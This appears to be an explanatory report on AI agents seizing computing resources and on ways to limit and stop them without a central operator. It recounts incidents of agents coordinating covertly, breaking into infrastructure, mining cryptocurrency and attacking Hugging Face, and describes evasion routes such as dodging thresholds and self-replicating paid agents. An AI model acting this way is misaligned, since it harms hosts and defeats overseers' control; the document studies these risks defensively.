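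Unsanctioned coordination isn't unique to OpenAI's models. Will Anderson also describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 agents from separate runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

### Why resources help with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources, because resources help achieve almost any goal. An agent could therefore seek computers without valuing them for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general idea instrumental convergence.

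For example, suppose agent A has 3 of the pool's ten GPU-hours, and each hour allows one attempt at its task with a 30% chance of success. Its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

If A took all ten hours, its chance of success would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%. The calculation doesn't depend on the task. If its principal rewards only success, A gains by taking hours that belong to B and C.

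The conclusion changes if taking hours has a drawback for A. Suppose each hour used is as bad for A as losing 10 percentage points of success. The fourth hour adds 10.3 points and the fifth only 7.2, so A would stop at four even if it could take all ten. Or suppose that A fails its task if somebody catches it taking extra hours. If the chance of being caught is c, taking all ten hours gives A a success rate of 97% × (1 − c). This is better than the 66% it gets by staying within its allocation only if enforcement is weak enough that c is below about 32%.

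In 2021, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and several colleagues proved that in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep more options open. But trained systems may not follow optimal strategies, and Turner has since cautioned against treating such results as predictions about how those systems will behave.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow criticised the argument that agents with very different goals will all tend to acquire resources. He studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found that rational ones tended to favour choices that kept options open and left less to chance, but had no general bias towards acquiring resources. Whether an extra machine helps depends on the goal and the situation. For example, an agent that has finished summarising a document gains nothing from another GPU.

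Critics can also argue that an agent trained to follow instructions may not maximise anything. The OpenClaw agents in the February experiment mostly waited for directions, although taking the initiative might have helped them finish. Supporters can reply that companies increasingly train agents to persist with difficult tasks, and that this training can reward agents for getting around limits, as OpenAI found. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how closely training makes agents resemble the idealised goal-seekers in the theory.

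Will Anderson argues that agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, because they need more computing and wider access and so are less likely to succeed alone. He therefore expects the groups that form to be more ambitious than the average agent. He considers the Hugging Face incident mixed evidence for this, since the agents looked for help when they were stuck but the group kept to the modest goal of passing a test.

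### A tendency, or bad tasks and weak isolation?

Each case has a more ordinary explanation, though for the mining it is incomplete.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Could taking more have helped with the task? | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict over a server | experiment | yes, because another agent's success meant failure | contradictory instructions and control over a shared machine |
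| OpenClaw agents | experiment | mostly no | requests with no clear end, and strangers who could give orders |
| Cryptocurrency mining | training run that went wrong | no benefit reported | weak isolation, which explains how but not why |
| Hugging Face | test that went wrong | yes, if it had revealed how to pass | impossible tasks and a service that agents shared |

None of these cases clearly shows an agent stockpiling computing power for later use. In the Hugging Face incident, one of the main coordinators hoped the company's systems were connected to its task, and appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection. An agent that valued access to computers in general would have had a reason to keep it anyway.

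The resource-seeking argument predicts that an agent will take resources when they might help with its task and nothing stops it, even if it doesn't stockpile them. An agent given an impossible task in a weakly isolated environment has both a reason to take resources and the opportunity. Bad task design and a tendency to take resources can therefore both help explain these cases. The cases give much less support to the stronger claim that capable agents will seek resources under most conditions.

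In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but a drop that large suggests that the behaviour depends on the conditions the models run under. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of circumstances, but elsewhere calls it a "warning shot" about capable agents without sufficient safeguards.

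Impossible tasks are not rare in ordinary work. A website may be down, a file may be missing, or an agent may have used up its hours with the job half done. If A's principal has told it to finish tonight, and a neighbour's idle machine is within reach, A is in much the same position as the agents with impossible tasks. The difference between 22% and 93% is suggestive, but OpenAI did not assign the agents' circumstances for that comparison. A better test would give agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, with and without an unprotected machine nearby, and count how often they used it.

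### What gets worse without an operator

Three of the four cases took place on systems that one company ran or rented, and in the fourth a research group set up every machine. Having a single operator therefore doesn't prevent contradictory instructions, open-ended requests or tasks that reward cheating. A company may even add risks, such as a single password shared by thousands of agents, which OpenAI's agents used to build their first message board.

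People who have the power to stop agents may also not use it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software service to exchange messages, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. After the outage on 4 July, they took the service offline and fixed the known weakness. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new message board by the next day.

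A single operator can find the cause more easily. Alibaba's team identified the agent behind the mining traffic because it could compare the firewall's alerts with the training records. In a household pool, one family's router might hold the alert while another family's computer held the agent's logs, and neither family would have to share them.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much slower this is across company boundaries. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had seen warning signs in its own systems before the attack and detected further suspicious activity there on 19 July, but it did not conclude until 20 July that this activity was probably related to the attack. Both companies had professional security teams and good reason to cooperate, but each had only part of the evidence, and the attackers had been running on OpenAI's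 machines.

It is also harder to tell whose agent did something. On the message board, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who its principal was. OpenAI could look this up in its own records, but an open network has no such records.

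Disputes are also harder to settle. When Anthropic's agents asked for a person to intervene, a single organisation could have chosen the backend language. If agents from two households fight over a third household's machine, the host can remove both, but nobody can decide which job matters more. The households would have to negotiate, and they may not even know that their agents were in conflict.

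Programs that agents leave behind are another problem. In the February experiment, each owner could find them on the agent's own machine. But an agent that uses ten strangers' computers could leave a program on each, and every host would have to notice it separately. In controlled experiments, some agents have copied themselves to other machines when researchers gave them the task and the means to do it.

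One advantage of separate ownership is that a mistake on one system doesn't automatically spread to the others. OpenAI's agents could find one another because they shared a service, and they behaved alike partly because about 95% of those involved ran on the same model. Households that use different models and passwords would be less likely to fail all at once. They would lose much of that protection if most of them used the same model. Will Anderson warns that something that leads one copy of a model to misbehave is likely to affect the others too.

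## Setting limits and stopping agents without a central operator

Several parties can intervene when an agent has left programs on ten strangers' computers, although no single command can stop it. Each host controls its own machine, the principal controls the agent's money and permissions, and the services the agent calls can refuse its requests.

### Limits on the host's machine

A host can run a stranger's job in a sandbox with its own files and a list of approved network addresses, to keep it away from the household's photos, passwords and other devices. A job can still get around the sandbox by using something the sandbox permits, as OpenAI's agents did when they exchanged messages through the service that installed their software.

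The host also has to decide where to check what the job does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that restrict agents. Some examine each tool call the agent makes, but if the call is "run this script", they may miss what the script does. Others work closer to the machine, such as ceLLMate, which intercepts the browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that supply the agent's tools.

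Hard caps on processor time, memory and network traffic limit a job that stays inside its sandbox but uses too much. Anthropic's agents used programs that contacted a system 30 times a second, and a cap of one request per second would have removed about 97% of that traffic. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on how fast an agent acts, how often it uses its tools and how much it consumes in total, but note that the right thresholds are hard to set. A limit of 200 tool calls stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed step, but it also stops an agent whose task needs 250. Because each host can cap only its own machine, an agent with jobs on ten hosts can send a website ten times as many requests as one host allows.

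A lease is a grant of resources that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Suppose agent A has a neighbour's GPU on a one-hour lease. If A's principal doesn't renew the lease before the hour is up, the host's software ends the job. This works even when a stop command can't reach the machine, and it ends forgotten programs without anyone having to find them.

The timer has to run outside the sandbox so the job can't change it. The principal has to renew the lease, because an agent that could renew its own lease would never have to stop. The host also has to enforce the lease, but a host paid by the hour may prefer to let the job run.

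### The cost of short leases

A short lease limits what an agent can use after its principal withdraws permission. Suppose an agent rents ten GPUs at 50 cents an hour each. The principal's computer tries to renew each lease halfway through its term and retries until it succeeds.

| Length of lease | Most the agent can use after a revocation | Renewals per day | Outages the work will survive |
|---|---|---|---|
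| 5 minutes | $0.42 | 5,760 | under 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | $5 | 480 | under 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | $120 | 20 | under 12 hours |

Renewal messages are small, so the main cost of short leases is lost work. If the principal's home connection drops for ten minutes every day, five-minute leases lapse every time. If each lapse destroys half an hour of unsaved work on all ten machines, the principal loses $2.50 a day, or $75 in 30 days. Five-minute leases save at most $4.58 per revocation compared with one-hour leases. That saving isn't worth the lost work if the agent can only waste GPU time, but the shorter leases may be worthwhile if the agent might attack somebody's systems. A host can reduce the loss by pausing a job when its lease lapses and deleting it an hour later, although a paused job may still occupy memory.

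The same trade-off arises with tokens, the digital passes that agents show to services. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses two ways to revoke them. A service can check each token with its issuer, which adds a network step to every transaction. Or tokens can expire after about five minutes, but then agents must keep refreshing them, which also causes delays.

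Delegation can let agents keep working for longer than a single lease allows. Suppose four agents form a chain, with the principal granting the first a five-minute lease and each agent granting one to the next. Each can renew the next one's lease just before its own runs out, so the last agent may keep working for 20 minutes after the principal revokes permission. Preventing agents from granting leases that outlast their own solves this problem. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that use cryptography to enforce this kind of limit, so that a holder can't pass on more than it received. All four leases then end within five minutes of the principal revoking permission, but every renewal has to pass down the whole chain.

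### Permissions, approvals and shared budgets

The principal can limit an agent wherever it runs by deciding what it may spend, which accounts it may use and which actions need approval. Narrow permissions can also rule out some ways of doing a task. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. The principal can allow the first method and forbid the second by giving the assistant permission to read the records but not to disclose them.

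Requiring approval for large commitments gives a person a chance to catch an expensive mistake. But if only purchases above $1,000 need approval, an agent can make eleven purchases of $900 without asking. A limit on the running total prevents this.

People also tire of approving requests. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each decision takes 30 seconds, its principal spends 100 minutes a day on them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals, while too few leave outdated permissions in force.

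A running total is hard to keep when an agent works in several places at once. Suppose two helpers share a budget of $100. Both check the balance at the same moment, see $100, and spend $80 each. A single ledger that approves payments one at a time prevents this, but neither helper can spend while the ledger is offline. Giving each helper $50 requires no shared ledger, but it blocks an $80 purchase that the full budget would have covered.

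### A revocation that arrives too late

Reid and colleagues give an example of a permission that changes while an agent is working. A company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and maintenance problems stretch the negotiations over a few days. Meanwhile, the principal realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. Because the supplier is another organisation, the company can't simply cancel the deal and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

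Suppose the principal cuts the limit at hour 30, and at hour 70 the agent agrees to pay $16,000. The agent has relied on the old limit for 40 hours after it changed. If the permission had been a 24-hour lease, the agent would have learned the new limit when it renewed the lease at hour 48, 22 hours before the deal. With a one-hour lease, it would have learned the new limit within an hour of the cut.

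But an agent can spend $20,000 in a second. If it had closed the deal two minutes after the change, even a five-minute lease might not have helped. Leases limit harm well when an agent uses a resource such as GPU time at a steady rate. For large single commitments, the agent should check its permission again immediately before it signs, as Reid and colleagues recommend. They also suggest a cooling-off period in which the principal can cancel, though the supplier would then have to hold the hardware without knowing whether the sale will stand.

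Agents that make many small requests need a different limit. At ten requests a second, an agent can make 3,000 in five minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests permissions that cover a fixed number of operations. If a permission covers 50 requests, the agent can make no more than 50, however late the revocation arrives.

### Why a cancelled task may continue

Even if a revocation arrives on time, work the agent has already set up may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a worker program that serves two principals. The first principal's agent queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The principal then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees that the agent's process has ended. The worker can still pick up the queued job and act on the reservation, for example by completing a purchase.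 Shutting down the worker would prevent this but would also end the second principal's legitimate work.

Two common standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Both treat cancellation as a request, so a reply accepting the request doesn't prove that all the underlying work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang propose a stricter procedure. The system first stops issuing permissions based on the principal's old authority. Every provider then blocks further actions that rely on that authority and reports what it had already accepted. The system then matches the messages that providers sent against those that others received, because a job in transit between two providers appears in neither one's queue. It declares the authority fully withdrawn only if everything matches. If a provider doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate",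 however long the principal waits.

The procedure gave the expected result in all 17 of Zhu and Wang's test cases, but none involved a real outside provider. It also requires providers to supply reliable evidence about unfinished work, which a household lending out its gaming PC may be unable to do. Leases would help here too, because the procedure accepts an enforced expiry as evidence about the permission that expired.

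### Finding out whose agent it was

If an agent gets past these limits, the people it affects need to know who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to link an agent or its actions to a person or company. Other agents wouldn't need to see the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, as internet providers can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own identifier. Investigators could then connect an agent to the helpers it created, and a service could block one copy without blocking every agent built on the same model.

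The main difficulty is providing identities for all agents. Reid and colleagues note that commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing security certificates automatically and for free, but nobody provides an equivalent for agents.

Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because no central provider can notify everyone who might check it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation down a chain of delegated tokens a "largely unsolved" problem. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard for passing security alerts between services almost immediately, is a partial remedy, but only where services have adopted it.

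Signed logs can help establish what happened. In a federation, each member could sign the records of its own agents' actions, which makes it hard to alter them later without detection. Suppose A's log records that it released a GPU at nine o'clock, but the host's log records the release at eleven. The signatures show that each side vouched for its record, but not which record is true.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) presents a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator shows the agent distinctive content, and the company that supplies the agent's model searches its data for traces of that content. In tests with real agents, distinctive wording worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade detection, and distinctive meanings could still be detected after paraphrasing. But the method needs a supplier with data to search, so it would have difficulty tracing an agent whose model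 runs on its owner's computer.

### Quotas and circuit breakers

A shared service can limit each user with a quota, but many users who stay within their quotas may still overload it together. A circuit breaker slows or halts activity when total use crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to interrupt crashes. A service that can handle 1,000 requests a minute might slow its heaviest users at 800, refuse new jobs at 900 and pause everything except essential work at 980.

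Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, also suggest watching for sudden rises in transactions between agents and for groups that take an unusual share of resources. They would keep the exact triggers secret, because an agent that knows a limit can stay just below it. After a full halt, activity would resume only once someone had identified the cause and, if necessary, contained it.

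A circuit breaker also stops users who did nothing wrong, so an attacker could trip it deliberately to shut everyone out. It measures traffic only on its own service, so if a group of agents spreads 3,500 requests a minute evenly over five services with breakers, each receives 700 and no breaker trips. Members of a federation can combine their figures, but in an open network nobody has the total.

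Reid and colleagues find that the components of a wider halt are well understood, but that no standards body has brought operators together to build one that works across platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt and interrupted other people's business.

### Proposals for shared infrastructure

Chan and colleagues include identities in a larger set of tools outside the agents. Their paper catalogues research directions, and many of its ideas extend what already exists.

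| Proposal | What it would do | What exists | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identities | connect actions to an agent and, where necessary, to its principal | logins and access keys for individual services | useful only if others recognise them |
| Certification | vouch for an agent's tools, autonomy or handling of data | audits of companies | certifiers may not check properly |
| Agent channels | let a service cut off agents without cutting off people | some interfaces designed for agents | agents may use the human route |
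| Oversight layers | flag risky actions so that a person or program can block them | features in some agent software | people may ignore frequent warnings |
| Incident reports | let people and agents report harm | reporting schemes for people | false reports |
| Rollbacks | undo an agent's actions | bank refunds, and a research system that restores a saved state | some actions can't be undone |

Certification has a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't. Rollbacks could make principals careless, since somebody else would bear the cost of reversing their agents' mistakes. But a principal can benefit from oversight layers and rollbacks even if few others adopt them.

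In a paper revised in May 2026, Tomašev and colleagues propose a more controlled system. They are concerned that groups of specialised agents could together reach a general ability that no member has alone. Agents would trade in a market separated from the open internet, with four layers of defence: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

To enter this market, an agent would need a cryptographic identity linked to its legal owner, and the link would extend to any agents it helped to create. Before a high-risk task, the agent would deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Creating new agents unusually fast could trigger strict quotas. Authorised overseers could interrupt an agent and any work it had passed to others, then safely restart everything if the alarm was false.

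The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four independently missed 10% of dangerous events, all four together would miss one in 10,000. If the same trick defeated every layer, the four together would still miss 10%.

Sandboxes, caps, expiring tokens and limits on request rates are in everyday use on ordinary computer systems. The tools for connecting them across many owners are much less developed, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures don't yet fully exist in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes traceable identity and interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. However, it finds that the evidence behind the principles varies and that methods for systems of many agents are still being researched.

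### An agent that pays for its own hosting

An agent that has its own money can avoid most of these limits. Reid and colleagues consider an agent that copies itself, obtains computing and evades shutdown. If such an agent controlled a digital wallet and rented machines from 20 owners, the end of a lease would not stop it, because it could pay to renew. The owners would also have little reason to evict a paying customer.

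Asking the hosts to remove the agent may not be enough. If each of the 20 hosts independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 36%. One remaining copy with access to the wallet could rent new machines.

However, the copies all need money to run. If each costs $12 a day and the agent has $240 but no income, it can run 20 copies for one day or one copy for 20 days. An agent that can earn money is much harder to stop. Suppose each copy earns $15 a day and starting another costs $30. Each copy's surplus of $3 a day pays for a new copy every ten days, so the number of copies grows by about 10% a day. If hosts remove 15% of the copies each day, the number halves in about two weeks, but if they remove only 5%, it doubles in about the same time.

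These figures are invented, and an agent might struggle to earn $15 a day reliably, but the example illustrates where others could intervene. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Marketplaces can refuse the agent's services, and if the agent uses a commercial model, the provider can cut off access. These measures are weaker against an agent that runs a freely downloadable model and accepts a currency that no company controls.

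Preventing an agent from replicating itself is easier than stopping it afterwards. A principal can keep control of the wallet and cap total spending and the number of copies. Reid and colleagues also suggest using a model that isn't capable enough to replicate itself in this way, but they consider the problem to be at the edge of what the organisation deploying the agent can handle.

### Whom a court or regulator can reach

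An agent isn't a legal person, so a court has to address the people and companies around it. These may include the principal, the software's developer, the hosts, the marketplace that connected them, the model provider and the payment company.

Whom record companies sued over file sharing depended on the network's design. Napster kept a central index of its users' songs and shut down its service in 2001 after American courts ruled against it. Later networks had no such index, so record companies sued individual users and the firms that distributed the software. In the 2005 Grokster case, the US Supreme Court held that a firm could be liable if it distributed software with the aim of promoting copyright infringement. The software could keep running on people's computers after its distributor lost in court.

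Rules that rely on large data centres have a similar limitation. Suppose a law requires every cloud provider to report customers who rent more than 1,000 GPUs. An agent could avoid being reported by renting one GPU from each of 1,001 households. If the rentals go through a marketplace, a regulator could require it to add them up, but this works only if the rentals can be traced to the same customer.

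Chan and colleagues warn that certifying cloud providers may achieve little if many people modify and run their own agents. They suggest collecting reports from those who deal with locally run agents, since no intermediary can monitor these, but leave open which organisations should respond to the reports. Rules for data centres are likely to remain more effective for training the most advanced models, which takes very large numbers of closely connected chips. But according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, models that anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Once someone has downloaded such a model, rules about where it was trained don't control where it runs.

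Even if the hosts are easy to find, they may not be able to help much. In some attestation systems, the hardware hides a job from the machine's owner, who can switch it off but can't judge whether it is harmful. Hosts may also be spread across several countries with separate courts. Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements so that harmful agents have no safe haven. They also suggest company law as a model for holding a group of agents responsible as one entity, but a company has registered directors and assets, which a loose group of agents might lack.

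### The case for dispersed control

A party that can halt every agent can also abuse that power. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals need some central infrastructure, and that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it and then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Chan and colleagues add that linking agents to names could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people, and that companies may design shared systems for their own financial benefit.

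Central control can also fail by accident. If one server renewed every job's lease, a two-hour outage would stop all the jobs on one-hour leases. When households issue their own renewals, the same outage in one home stops only that household's jobs.

These are strong objections to a single switch for the whole network, but they don't apply to every limit. A household that caps a stranger's job on its own PC gains no power over anyone else's machine. When a decision has to cover a whole federation, the members can divide the power to halt among several organisations. Suppose five organisations hold keys and any three can order a halt. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, there is about a 0.9% chance that at least three are corrupt. If each has a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency, at least three will be available about 99% of the time. Both figures get worse if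 the organisations depend on the same software or answer to the same government.
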